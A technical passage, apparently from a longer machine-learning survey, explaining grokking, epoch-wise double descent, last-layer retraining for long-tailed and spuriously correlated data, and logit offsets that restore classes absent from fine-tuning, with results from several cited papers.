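Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. With a large α, tiny changes in the parameters are enough to fit the training labels, so the features can stay almost the same. Raising α lengthened the delay, and a low enough α removed it, both on MNIST and in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition. The delay also depended on the amount of training data. In one of their tasks, the target was half the square of a weighted sum of D inputs. A network with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples to learn it, while one that adapts its features needs only on the order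 of D. Grokking occurred when the number of examples was between these two amounts, so that the network could generalise only by learning features.

The delay in grokking persisted when they fixed every output weight at 1, which is strong evidence against blaming grokking on the output layer alone. A fixed output layer cannot learn too fast, so all the memorising in that network must have happened in the layer before it. Their networks also grokked without weight decay, a training rule that shrinks the weights, and even as the weights grew. This contradicts explanations that require the weights to shrink, although *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of weight size as unclear.

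Chou and colleagues found that features change before grokking, which rules out the strictest version of the lazy account for the networks they tested. But they multiplied the final layer's initial weights by only 1 or 2, so their results provide little evidence about networks deliberately made lazy with a much larger output scale. A gradual version of the account also fits their data. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives a fast phase, in which a network approaches the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift towards the rich one. Features could improve throughout that drift, before accuracy on new inputs rises.

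### Double descent and wrong labels

In epoch-wise double descent, a network's error on new examples falls, rises and then falls again during training, while its training loss falls throughout. Researchers usually produce it by giving some training images wrong labels. Chou and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with 512 features, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. They gave random wrong labels to 10% or 20% of the 50,000 training images.

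A linear probe predicted the correct labels more accurately than the network did on both training and test images. The features therefore separated the true classes better than the output did. If the probe was also trained on correct labels, some of its advantage came from information that the network lacked.

Wrong labels could cause this gap because each image updates the output-layer row for its labelled class in proportion to 1 − p_y, whether or not the label y is correct. Once the network fits the correctly labelled images, 1 − p_y is close to zero for them but still large for many mislabelled ones. The remaining updates then come mostly from mislabelled images.

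The features deteriorated too. As test accuracy fell, the probe stopped improving, the critical dimension rose, and the features became less aligned with the true labels. When test accuracy recovered, the features of the training images had become more closely aligned with the noisy labels than with the true ones. None of these changes occurred in training without label noise.

Stronger evidence that learning speeds cause double descent comes from Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*. They start from linear regression on n examples. Input i has variance s_i², true weight θ_i and step size η_i, and the labels have noise variance σ². After t steps, this input contributes approximately

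s_i² θ_i² (1 − η_i s_i²)^{2t} + (σ²/n) [1 − (1 − η_i s_i²)^t]²

to the test error. The first term is signal the model has yet to learn, and it shrinks with training. The second is noise the model has fitted, and it grows. Their sum falls and then rises, at a speed set by η_i s_i². In one of their examples, two inputs have variances of 1 and 0.0225 with equal step sizes, so the model learns the first about 44 times as fast. Test error falls as it learns the first input, rises as it fits noise there, and falls again as it learns the second. A larger step size for the slow input makes the two low points coincide and removes the double descent.

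Other researchers reached similar conclusions from different models. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) attributes the second fall in test error to slowly learned patterns that begin to help while quickly learned ones overfit. In the model from *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (Stephenson and Lee, 2021), the second fall occurs only above a critical level of noise.

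### Which part learns first?

The order in which layers learn can differ between image classifiers. Heckel and Yilmaz found that the feature layers of a five-layer network learned faster than its final layer, while in ResNet-18 the later layers learned faster than the early ones. In both networks, they could remove double descent by changing the step sizes of different layers, so the order depends partly on the training settings.

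The number of passes through the data may also matter. The 31-million-parameter language models trained on each stretch of text once, so they had little opportunity to lower their loss by memorising individual examples. One of the networks that grokked on modular addition trained on the same 3,164 pairs 2,000 times. Neither He and colleagues nor Chou and colleagues varied the number of passes to test this.

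Whether a new output layer would help depends on whether the features or the old output layer is lagging. Pythia-1B's hidden states from early in training supported better predictions when He and colleagues substituted an output layer from later in training. In a network that has memorised its training set, a new output layer can help only as far as the features already separate new inputs, and retraining it on the same examples may reproduce the memorised answers.

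## Why can retraining only the output layer repair a biased classifier?

Retraining the output layer can repair a biased classifier if the features still separate the classes and the bias lies in how that layer weights them. This often happens with two kinds of biased training data. In long-tailed data, a few classes have many examples and most have few, so the network seldom predicts the rare ones. In data with spurious correlations, a cue such as the background of a photograph predicts the label during training but not in general. Correcting the bias against rare classes often takes only adding a constant to each class's score or rescaling it. Correcting for a spurious cue requires new weights, fitted to data in which the cue no longer predicts the label.

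### How class frequencies enter the logits

By Bayes' rule, the probability of class y given input x is proportional to P(x|y), which is how typical the input is of the class, times P(y), the class's share of the data. For a common class C and a rare class R,

log [P(C|x) / P(R|x)] = log [P(x|C) / P(x|R)] + log [P(C) / P(R)].

Cross-entropy training moves the softmax probabilities towards P(y|x), so C's lead over R in the logits approaches this sum. If C has 99 examples for every one of R, the last term is log 99, about 4.6. For an input that is e³ (about 20) times as likely among R examples as among C examples, the features put R ahead by 3, but C still leads by 1.6 overall and gets a probability of 83%.

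Predicting C is best if 99% of future inputs also come from C, but it is a poor choice if both classes matter equally, as they do when one is a rare disease or species. Researchers therefore often report balanced error, which is the average of the error rates for each class.

The output layer can encode class frequencies in the constants b. The gradient for b_c is the average probability the network gives to class c minus that class's share of the training data, so b_c stops changing only when the two match. The layer can also lengthen the rows of common classes, which enlarges their logits. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) found that image classifiers tended to have longer rows for classes with more training images, while b had a negligible effect.

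### Training the two parts separately

Before this work, the usual remedy was to rebalance the data or the loss while training the whole network. Kang and colleagues asked whether the features needed rebalancing. They used ImageNet-LT, a subset of the ImageNet photograph collection with 1,000 classes, between 5 and 1,280 training images per class, and a balanced test set. They first trained a ResNeXt-50 image classifier in the ordinary way for 90 epochs. They then froze its features, reset the output layer, and trained that layer for 10 more epochs on the same images, sampling every class equally often.

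| Training method | Accuracy, classes with over 100 images | 20–100 images | Under 20 images | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| Whole network trained with equal sampling | 61.8% | 40.1% | 15.5% | 45.1% |
| Ordinary training, then whole network retrained | 55.4% | 45.3% | 24.5% | 46.3% |
| Ordinary training, then output layer retrained | 61.5% | 46.2% | 27.0% | 49.5% |

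Accuracy on the rarest classes more than tripled without any change to the features. Sampling all classes equally from the start of training helped these classes much less, perhaps because each image in a five-image class then appeared 256 times as often as each image in a 1,280-image class, so the network could memorise the rare images.

The problem did not require fully retraining the output layer. In another test, Kang and colleagues kept the direction of every weight row and learned only one scaling factor per class, which gave 49.9% overall accuracy. A nearest-class-mean classifier reached 47.3%.

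### Correcting the logits without retraining

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, removed the frequency term directly. If π_y is the share of class y in the training data, their corrected prediction is the class with the highest value of

f_y(x) − τ log π_y.

With τ = 1, this cancels the frequency term exactly if the network's probabilities are accurate. In the example above, it removes C's advantage of 4.6 and leaves R ahead by 3. Neural networks are often overconfident or underconfident, and tuning τ can compensate for that.

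On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, the correction lowered balanced error from 27.2% to 22.6% with τ = 1, and to 19.1% with the best τ. With τ = 1, it lowered balanced error from 53.1% to 49.7% on ImageNet-LT and from 38.7% to 34.0% on iNaturalist, which contains photographs of more than 8,000 species. Menon and colleagues also tried adding log π_y to the logits during training and leaving it out at test time, so that the network's own logits did not have to encode the class frequencies. This gave a slightly lower error on ImageNet-LT, 48.9%.

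Rescaling the rows is less dependable. When Menon and colleagues trained with the Adam optimiser, common classes no longer had the longest rows, so dividing each row by its length did not correct the imbalance. Rescaling also cannot make the classifier choose a rare class whose logit is negative when another class's logit is positive, whereas subtracting an offset can.

The training counts may also not reflect how much bias the network has learned. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) instead estimates each class's frequency from the average probability the trained network gives it. Applying this method on top of Kang and colleagues' retrained output layer raised accuracy from 49.6% to 50.1% on ImageNet-LT and from 71.2% to 72.6% on iNaturalist, so equal sampling had left some bias. A count-based formula also fails for classes absent from the training data, because log 0 is undefined.

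None of these corrections makes rare classes as easy to recognise as common ones. In *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023), a network trained on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100 with both logit adjustment and extra data augmentation still scored only 26.1% on rare classes, compared with 62.4% on common ones. Adding equal sampling raised rare-class accuracy to 31.4% but reduced common-class accuracy to 48.7% and lowered overall accuracy. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) says logit adjustment assumes that inputs from a class look alike in training and testing. A few training images cannot cover the variety within a class, and the features of new images from rare classes stay widely scattered. An offset moves the threshold between two classes but does not reduce their overlap.

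### A cue that works only in training

Waterbirds is a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the 4,795 training images, the background matches the bird. Only 240 images show a landbird on water or a waterbird on land. A network can therefore score well on average by using the background, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

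Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, then replaced its output layer with one fitted to about 500 held-out images, with equal numbers from each group. Since the network's 2,048 features far outnumber the images, they added a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They also averaged the weights from ten fits to different balanced subsets. The same procedure worked on three other datasets, including two text datasets for which they used a BERT model.

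| Dataset and task | Misleading cue | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA, blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI, how two sentences relate | Words such as "no" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments, toxic or not | Mentions of religion, race or gender | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

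Average accuracy fell because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the cue usually helps. Group DRO, a leading method, retrains the whole network and needs group labels for all the training data. Its worst-group accuracies on the same four datasets were 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9%.

The biased network's features did encode the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network only on images whose backgrounds matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%.

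### Why the easier cue gets so much weight

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the logits for a whole image are close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. When the bird and background favor different classes, the one that contributes more decides the prediction. A model with two features shows how the background can come to contribute more.

Let y be 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. One feature, for the bird, always equals y. The other, for the background, is 3 for water and −3 for land, and has the same sign as y in 95% of images. Let u be the waterbird row minus the landbird row, starting at zero. Each training step changes u by a multiple of the average of

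(1 − p_y) y φ(x).

At first p_y is ½ for every image, so the first step changes each weight in proportion to the average of y times its feature. That average is 1 for the bird and 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 2.7 for the background, so a step that raises the bird's weight to 0.3 raises the background's to 0.81. Because the background feature is also three times as large, it contributes 2.43 to the score, while the bird feature contributes only 0.3. The network then gives the right answer a probability of 94% on matched images and 11% on mismatched ones. Most of the loss is gone, and the gradient on the bird's weight has fallen to about a fifth of its initial value.

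If the output layer had only these two features, errors on mismatched images would keep raising the weight on the bird feature until it outweighed the background. But an output layer with 2,048 features can fit 240 mismatched training images using details specific to each one, just as it could fit random labels. Once it fits them, little gradient remains to reduce the weight on the background.

Balancing the data changes the first step. If half the backgrounds match, the background's average is 3 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0, so its weight stays at zero while the bird's weight grows.

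In the model, the background feature is larger by assumption, which could happen if the earlier layers learn simple patterns first. But the background is not always the stronger cue. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the same images to name the background, the networks relied on the bird. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that there is still no substantial theory of why networks learn both cues, and that it is also an open question how retraining shifts weight between them.

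### What the new output layer needs to see

Balancing the classes is not enough to remove a spurious cue, because the cue can still predict the class when all classes have the same number of examples. Kirichenko and colleagues tested several ways to choose the data for the new output layer.

| Data for the new output layer | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Training images, classes sampled equally | 74.5% | 52.9% |
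| Training images, groups sampled equally | 76.5% | 56.1% |
| Held-out images, groups sampled equally | 89.2% | 67.7% |
| Training images, groups cut to equal size | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| Held-out images, groups cut to equal size | 92.9% | 88.3% |

The last two rows also benefit from the weight penalty and the averaging, so cutting the groups to equal size doesn't account for all of their advantage. In the fourth row, each fit to Waterbirds used 224 images, 56 from each group. Learning one scaling factor per class, which worked well on ImageNet-LT, gave only 40.0% on Waterbirds because the error depends on the background as well as the class.

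Held-out images work better because the earlier layers have already fitted the training images, so a mismatched training image can have different features from a new mismatched image. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues trained the earlier layers without any images of blond men and used those images only to fit the output layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 80.7% to 89.0%.

Earlier researchers had reported gains from retraining even when the held-out data were as imbalanced as the training data. Hill and colleagues tested this by varying the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, separately for the original training and the retraining. To make the comparison fair, they gave the ordinary networks the held-out images as extra training data. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. They attribute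 the earlier gains mostly to unnoticed balancing. For example, the held-out set for Waterbirds was more balanced than the training set.

They had first suspected neural collapse, the late-training state in which the features of each class shrink to one point, but saw no sign of it even after three times the usual amount of training. Retraining only the output layer at a given balance gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network at that balance. This was clearest on CivilComments, where imbalance in the original training had therefore done little lasting damage to the features.

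Balanced data is still hard to find, because someone has to know what the misleading cue is and label it. Automatic feature reweighting, one method that Hill and colleagues examined, avoids group labels by weighting each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability the original network gave to the correct class. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. Minority groups contain more of the network's mistakes, so this roughly balances the groups, but it also gives extra weight to mislabeled examples. Most such methods still use some group labels to choose settings like γ.

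### Unfamiliar kinds of data

The same question arises when test inputs come from a new domain, such as sketches for a network trained on photographs. In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on several domains, froze its features and fitted a new output layer on data that included the unseen domain. They called this "cheating" because the benchmark forbids using that data. The new layer was 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the best existing methods. It was usually about as accurate as a whole network trained on all the domains, though it trailed by about 5 points on a few. Output layers fitted to features from before fine-tuning were less accurate, so having thousands of features to choose from does not fully explain the result.

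Finding that output layer without data from the new domain was much harder. Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed rescaling each domain's features to a common mean and spread before fitting the layer. Compared with an ordinary output layer on the same features, this gained about 3 points in each domain of the Office-Home benchmark. On another benchmark, VLCS, results ranged from a gain of 2.4 points to a loss of 3.6.

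### When the features are too weak

Retraining the output layer works well on Waterbirds largely because of pre-training. Kirichenko and colleagues got 88.7% worst-group accuracy by fitting an output layer to ImageNet features that had never been fine-tuned on Waterbirds. Without pre-training, the network scored 6.9%, and a new output layer raised that only to 53.9%. The Waterbirds result is therefore weak evidence that networks learn the real cue from biased data. CelebA, a much larger dataset, provides better evidence, since a new output layer raised the worst-group accuracy of a network without pre-training from 39.8% to 85.0%.

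A network can fail to learn a harder cue when a simpler one always predicts the label. Kirichenko and colleagues joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck, and in training each digit always appeared with the same vehicle. As a control, they trained a network on the digits alone and gave it a new output layer for the vehicles. It identified 61.4% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The network trained on the joined images did about as well, so it had learned little about the vehicles. When the pairing held in only 99% of the training images, a new output layer could identify the vehicle almost as accurately as a network trained on the vehicles alone.

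Features can also encode the right cue too weakly for a new output layer to fully correct the bias. When an object's shape conflicts with its texture, as in a cat with elephant skin, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet follows the shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its output layer on 1.2 million images with altered textures, which raised that share to 34.0% but cut accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%. A network trained on the altered images from the start follows the shape 81.4% of the time.

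## What is lost when a classifier is fine-tuned on only some of its classes?

A classifier fine-tuned on only some of its classes mostly stops predicting the others, but it can usually still tell them apart. These absent classes, which it learned in pre-training but which don't occur in the fine-tuning data, are common in practice. For example, an ecologist who adapts a species classifier to a new camera trap (a fixed camera that photographs passing animals) has pictures only of the species that have passed so far. The failure to predict absent classes is an extreme form of the class-frequency bias in long-tailed data.

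### A large drop in accuracy

Tu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Transfer*, measured the loss of accuracy on Office-Home, a dataset of 65 kinds of object in four styles, including clip art and ordinary photographs. They trained a ResNet-50 on all 65 classes in one style, fine-tuned it on 30 of them in another, and tested it on all 65 in the new style. Averaged over six pairs of styles, fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 22.4% on the 35 classes left out of fine-tuning, and from 63.9% to 53.5% on all 65.

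Such errors can be dangerous. In a deliberately extreme test, Tu and colleagues took CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and fine-tuned it on six non-toxic species of fungi. They then showed it six toxic species that look similar. Fine-tuning raised the share of toxic fungi that the model labelled as non-toxic from 46.7% to 96.7%.

Tu and colleagues treated the drop as forgetting and built a training method to prevent it. They froze the output layer and added penalties to preserve the relations between absent classes and to stop the features from collapsing into a few dimensions. They also trained copies of the network on different subsets of the classes and averaged the updates, so that biases towards particular classes would partly cancel. On Office-Home, the method kept absent-class accuracy at 66.5% and raised overall accuracy to 72.0%.

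Mai and colleagues, a group that included several of the same researchers, then asked which part of the ordinary fine-tuned network was at fault.

### Choosing a group, then a class

Let S be the set of fine-tuned classes, U the absent classes and Y all of them together. Multiplying and dividing by the sum of exp(f_k) over U splits the softmax probability of an absent class c into two factors:

p(c|x) = [Σ_{k∈U} exp(f_k) / Σ_{k∈Y} exp(f_k)] × [exp(f_c) / Σ_{k∈U} exp(f_k)].

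The first factor is the probability that the image belongs to any absent class. The second is the probability that it belongs to class c, given that it belongs to an absent class. A network can be excellent at estimating the second factor even if it fails completely on the first.

Suppose a network fine-tuned on sketches of dogs and cats receives a sketch of a truck, and that trucks and buses are absent classes.

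| | Dog | Cat | Truck | Bus | Probability of an absent class | Probability of truck among absent classes | Probability of truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 73% | 73% | 53% |
| After fine-tuning | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5% | 88% | 4% |
| After, with 4 added to absent logits | 6 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 73% | 88% | 64% |

A network fine-tuned on classes that include dogs but not trucks or buses can get better at telling trucks from buses, yet label a truck a dog. Adding a constant γ to the logit of every class absent from fine-tuning multiplies the odds of an absent class against a fine-tuned one by e^γ, but doesn't change the odds between two absent classes.

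The truck sketch needs an offset above 3. A dog sketch that scores 8 for dog and 3 for truck stays correct with any offset below 5, so an offset of 4 works for both. But the same offset causes a new mistake on a dog sketch that scores 5 for dog and 3 for truck, so it can correct errors on one group while adding errors on the other.

### Only the first factor breaks

Mai and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 trained on photographs of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They fine-tuned it on a random half of the classes in ImageNet-R, which has paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 classes, or in ImageNet-S, which has sketches of all 1,000. They then tested it on every class in the new style. They repeated the test on Office-Home, and with CLIP on eight datasets from VTAB, a collection of image recognition tasks.

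Acc_{A/B} is the accuracy on images from classes in A when the network may choose only among the classes in B. Acc_{U/Y} is the ordinary accuracy on absent classes, which requires both factors to be right. Acc_{U/U} removes the fine-tuned classes from the options, so it depends only on the second factor.

On ImageNet-S, Acc_{U/Y} fell from 23.4% to 5.3%, while Acc_{U/U} rose from 29.6% to 55.2%. The network became almost twice as accurate at telling absent classes apart in sketches, even though it had not trained on any sketches of them. The gains were smaller on Office-Home, where average Acc_{U/U} rose from 71.5% to 73.7%, and on VTAB, where it rose from 64.6% to 68.9%. Acc_{U/Y} dropped on both.

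Mai and colleagues also tested the features with a nearest-class-mean classifier, computing each class's average from held-out images of all classes, including the absent ones. Across ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S, its average accuracy on absent classes rose from 32.5% with the pre-trained features to 50.5% with the fine-tuned ones. The network's own accuracy on those classes fell from 23.8% to 3.5%. On Office-Home, nearest-class-mean accuracy rose from 73.7% to 75.8%.

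The pre-trained features are a good control because both classifiers had labelled images of the absent classes, so those labels cannot explain the improvement. Because the classifier chose among all classes, the fine-tuned features must also separate many absent-class images from the fine-tuned classes. This comparison helps diagnose the problem, but users cannot apply the same method as a fix because they have no images of the absent classes from which to compute averages.

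### Restoring the absent classes with an offset

The repair Mai and colleagues propose is the logit offset from the example. The prediction becomes the class with the highest value of

f_c(x) + γ·1[c ∈ U],

where the last term adds γ for absent classes only. They call this calibration, a word that more often means matching a network's confidence to its accuracy, as in *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025).

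Choosing γ is difficult without images of the absent classes. The paper's first method, the average logit gap, takes the average logit of the incorrect fine-tuned classes for each fine-tuning image and subtracts the average logit of the absent classes. This difference estimates the bias because all of these classes are wrong for the image and the two averages were similar in the pre-trained network.

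The second method, pseudo cross-validation, simulates the problem by splitting the fine-tuned classes into two sets, fine-tuning the original network on one, and treating the other as absent. Because labelled images of both sets are available, the method can find the γ that balances their accuracies. Repeating this with three different splits makes the estimate more stable but requires three extra rounds of fine-tuning.

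The table gives accuracies when the classifier can choose among all classes. The "best" offset is the one that worked best on the test images, so its accuracy is an upper bound that users can't count on reaching.

| Network | ImageNet-R and S, fine-tuned classes | ImageNet-R and S, absent | Office-Home, fine-tuned classes | Office-Home, absent | VTAB, fine-tuned classes | VTAB, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
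| Pre-trained | 23.5% | 23.8% | 61.8% | 65.5% | 59.3% | 57.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3% | 3.5% | 88.3% | 22.4% | 86.4% | 39.1% |
| With average logit gap | 80.3% | 30.5% | 87.7% | 44.9% | 85.3% | 48.2% |
| With pseudo cross-validation | 60.1% | 54.0% | 82.3% | 63.1% | 47.1% | 67.8% |
| With best offset on test data | 73.6% | 47.6% | 79.1% | 66.9% | 75.6% | 62.8% |
| Method of Tu and colleagues | 62.1% | 23.1% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 83.9% | 43.5% |
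| Fine-tuned on all classes | 72.4% | 69.8% | 81.2% | 82.9% | 79.8% | 81.3% |

Neither practical method for choosing the offset is reliable. The average logit gap barely lowers accuracy on the fine-tuned classes but recovers only part of the accuracy lost on absent ones. Pseudo cross-validation comes close to the best offset on Office-Home but overshoots badly on VTAB, where overall accuracy drops to 57.4%, below the pre-trained network's 58.3%.

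The uncorrected network's high accuracy on the fine-tuned classes is also inflated. It scores 81.3% on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S, compared with 72.4% for a network fine-tuned on all classes, because it rarely predicts the other half of the classes.

No offset can raise Acc_{U/Y} above Acc_{U/U}, because an absent class that scores highest among all classes also scores highest among the absent ones. The Office-Home and VTAB results are within this limit, but the ImageNet results are not. The published Acc_{U/U} is 37.9% for ImageNet-R and 55.2% for ImageNet-S, an average of 46.6%, yet two of the corrected networks score 47.6% and 54.0%. Mai and colleagues may have used a larger set of possible answers to calculate the 37.9%. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the exact size of the recovery on ImageNet-R is uncertain.

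To compare networks without choosing a single offset γ, Mai and colleagues varied γ over its whole range, plotted accuracy on absent classes against accuracy on fine-tuned classes, and measured the area under the curve. A larger area means a better trade-off between the two accuracies. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S, the area was 0.083 for the pre-trained network, 0.317 for Tu and colleagues' method and 0.439 for ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning also had the largest area on VTAB and Office-Home, though by smaller margins. Its features and output rows were therefore the most useful of the three, even though its uncorrected predictions on absent classes were the worst.

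### Why the absent classes stay distinct

The output layer gets no examples of absent classes, but their rows still change. An absent class is wrong for every fine-tuning image, so a training step of size η changes its row by

Δw_c = −η Σ_i p_c(x_i) φ(x_i).

If two absent classes get similar probabilities on the fine-tuning images, their rows move by nearly the same vector, −v. The lead of one over the other on any image is then unchanged:

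(w_c − v)·φ(x) − (w_k − v)·φ(x) = (w_c − w_k)·φ(x).

A ResNet's features are never negative, so φ(x)·v is positive for almost any image, and the logits of the absent classes fall together. The size of the drop varies from image to image because φ(x)·v depends on x, so a single constant γ can correct the bias only approximately.

Mai and colleagues' measurements fit this account. They found that the changes to absent rows pointed in very similar directions, whereas those to fine-tuned rows did not. They also scored how well fine-tuning preserved the pattern of similarities between rows, with 1 meaning no change. On the ImageNet datasets, the score was 0.999 for absent classes and 0.969 for fine-tuned ones. More directly, for absent-class images from ImageNet-S, the logits of the correct class and the highest-scoring other absent class both fell during fine-tuning, while the difference between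 them held steady.

The rows of fine-tuned classes also grew longer, but this explains little of the bias. When Mai and colleagues gave all rows the same length, accuracy on the absent classes rose only from 22.4% to 29.8% on Office-Home and from 3.5% to 3.8% on the ImageNet datasets.

The image style may add to the bias. During fine-tuning, every sketch belongs to a fine-tuned class, so the sketch style becomes a cue for that group, much like the backgrounds in Waterbirds. *Target Domain Data induces Negative Transfer in Mixed Domain Training* (2023) describes this effect in a related setting, where networks trained on some classes in one style and the rest in another. When given an image of the second group in the first group's style, the networks tended to pick a class from the first group. The problem began to fade once images in the missing style amounted to about 5–20% of those in the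 substitute style. Adding even a modest number of new-style images of the absent classes might therefore help.

### How features can improve for classes with no examples

Mai and colleagues explain the better features with a simplified network in which the features are a linear function of the input, z = Ux. One training step on N images changes the features of any other image x by

Δz = −(η/N) Σ_i g_i (x_i·x),

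where g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of training image i. The features of an absent-class image thus move in the same directions as those of the training images, and most strongly with the images whose inputs have the largest inner product with its own. If turning photographs into sketches affects trucks and buses in the same way, a correction learned from sketches of buses also helps with trucks.

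The formula allows for harm as well. For cross-entropy,

−g_i = w_{y_i} − Σ_c p_c(x_i) w_c,

which points towards the row of the training image's own class. A truck that resembles the training buses moves towards the row for "bus" too, and this raises the wrong logit. Whether the shared correction outweighs the pull towards the wrong class is a matter for experiment.

Mai and colleagues illustrate the helpful case with four classes of two-dimensional points. They shifted each absent class in the same direction as one of the fine-tuned classes, and after fine-tuning, the features of the absent classes followed those of the closest fine-tuned class. But they built this shared shift into the data, so the example cannot show that real images behave the same way. They call the explanation preliminary.

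Tu and colleagues found evidence of harm when they fine-tuned CLIP on one dataset and tested it on others, with only each test dataset's class names as options. Accuracy fell most on the datasets most similar to the one used for fine-tuning. Competition from the fine-tuned classes cannot explain the drop, because those classes were not among the options. Either the features had become worse or they no longer matched the output rows that CLIP derives from the class names.

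### Freezing the output layer moves the bias into the features

The fault seems to lie in the output, so freezing the output layer might be a safeguard. Tu and colleagues considered it crucial. On Office-Home, accuracy on the absent classes after fine-tuning was 43.4% with the layer frozen and 22.4% without. Mai and colleagues repeated the comparison but examined the features.

| Parts that fine-tuning changes | ImageNet-R and S, nearest-class-mean accuracy on absent classes | ImageNet-R and S, trade-off area | Office-Home, nearest-class-mean accuracy on absent classes | Office-Home, trade-off area |
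|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-trained) | 32.5% | 0.083 | 73.7% | 0.499 |
| Features and output layer | 50.5% | 0.439 | 75.8% | 0.632 |
| Features only | 36.3% | 0.356 | 69.5% | 0.603 |
| Output layer only | 32.5% | 0.218 | 73.7% | 0.595 |

With the output layer frozen, the features improved much less on the ImageNet datasets, and on Office-Home they became worse for absent classes than before fine-tuning. Mai and colleagues suggest that the loss pushes absent logits down whether or not the output layer is frozen. Trainable output rows would account for most of that decrease, but if the rows are frozen, the earlier layers would have to change the features until the absent classes score low. The results fit this hypothesis, though no experiment tested it directly.

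Freezing therefore improves the network's raw accuracy on absent classes but leaves it with worse features. A comparison based on raw predictions would favor freezing, even though it makes the network harder to repair.

The last row shows how much a biased output layer can hide. Better features account for more than half of the improvement in the trade-off on the ImageNet datasets, but they contribute little on Office-Home, where training only the output layer gives most of the improvement.

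### Where the pattern weakens

Fine-tuning on a random half of the classes is a favourable test, because most absent classes resemble a fine-tuned one. Mai and colleagues made the test harder by fine-tuning on 118 dog classes from ImageNet-S, then on 218 mammal classes and 398 animal classes, which left vehicles and household objects among the absent classes. The trade-off was still better than the pre-trained network's, but it improved less than with randomly chosen classes, as the update formula predicts, because dogs have little in common with trucks. Gains were also smaller with very few fine-tuning classes, especially on Office-Home.

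The choice of optimiser also matters. With stochastic gradient descent, the results on Office-Home were robust when Mai and colleagues varied the learning rate a thousandfold and tried three levels of weight decay. Adam and other optimisers that adapt the step size for each parameter did noticeably worse at badly chosen settings, but matched stochastic gradient descent when the learning rate was small enough. Large updates can damage the features, and longer training on more data may have a similar effect. In a transfer from art to clip art, Tu and colleagues fine-tuned for the same number of steps on either 10% of the images per class or the full set. Accuracy on the absent classes was 19.7% with the smaller set and 9.1% with the full one.

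The size of the bias also depends on the architecture. On ImageNet-S, a vision transformer's absent-class accuracy fell only from 21.9% to 19.3%, while ResNet-50's fell to 5.3%. Both models became much better at telling absent classes apart.

Some datasets differ from the average. On Flowers102, nearest-class-mean accuracy on absent classes fell from 92.1% to 88.5%, and Acc_{U/U} fell from 74.1% to 71.4%. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, fine-tuning raised Acc_{U/U} to 47.5%, but a nearest-class-mean classifier reached 87.5% on the same absent classes even when choosing among all ten classes. An offset could not raise accuracy on those absent classes above 47.5%. Closing the gap would require new output rows, perhaps because the ones derived from CLIP's class names fit satellite images poorly.

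The clearest counterexample is iWildCam, which comes from camera traps, the application that motivated the research. Mai and colleagues fine-tuned on the earlier photographs from each location and tested on later ones. Absent-class accuracy fell from 25.9% to 0.6%, and this time Acc_{U/U} also fell, from 33.9% to 27.3%. The trade-off area shrank from 0.156 to 0.130, so fine-tuning did harm at the average location even when the offset was allowed to vary. But nearest-class-mean accuracy on absent classes barely changed, from 32.0% to 31.8%. The features still separated the absent species about as well as before, but the output rows no longer matched those features. Mai and colleagues attribute the failure to seasonal changes and animal migration, which make later photographs differ from earlier ones even within a species.

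### Vision-language models

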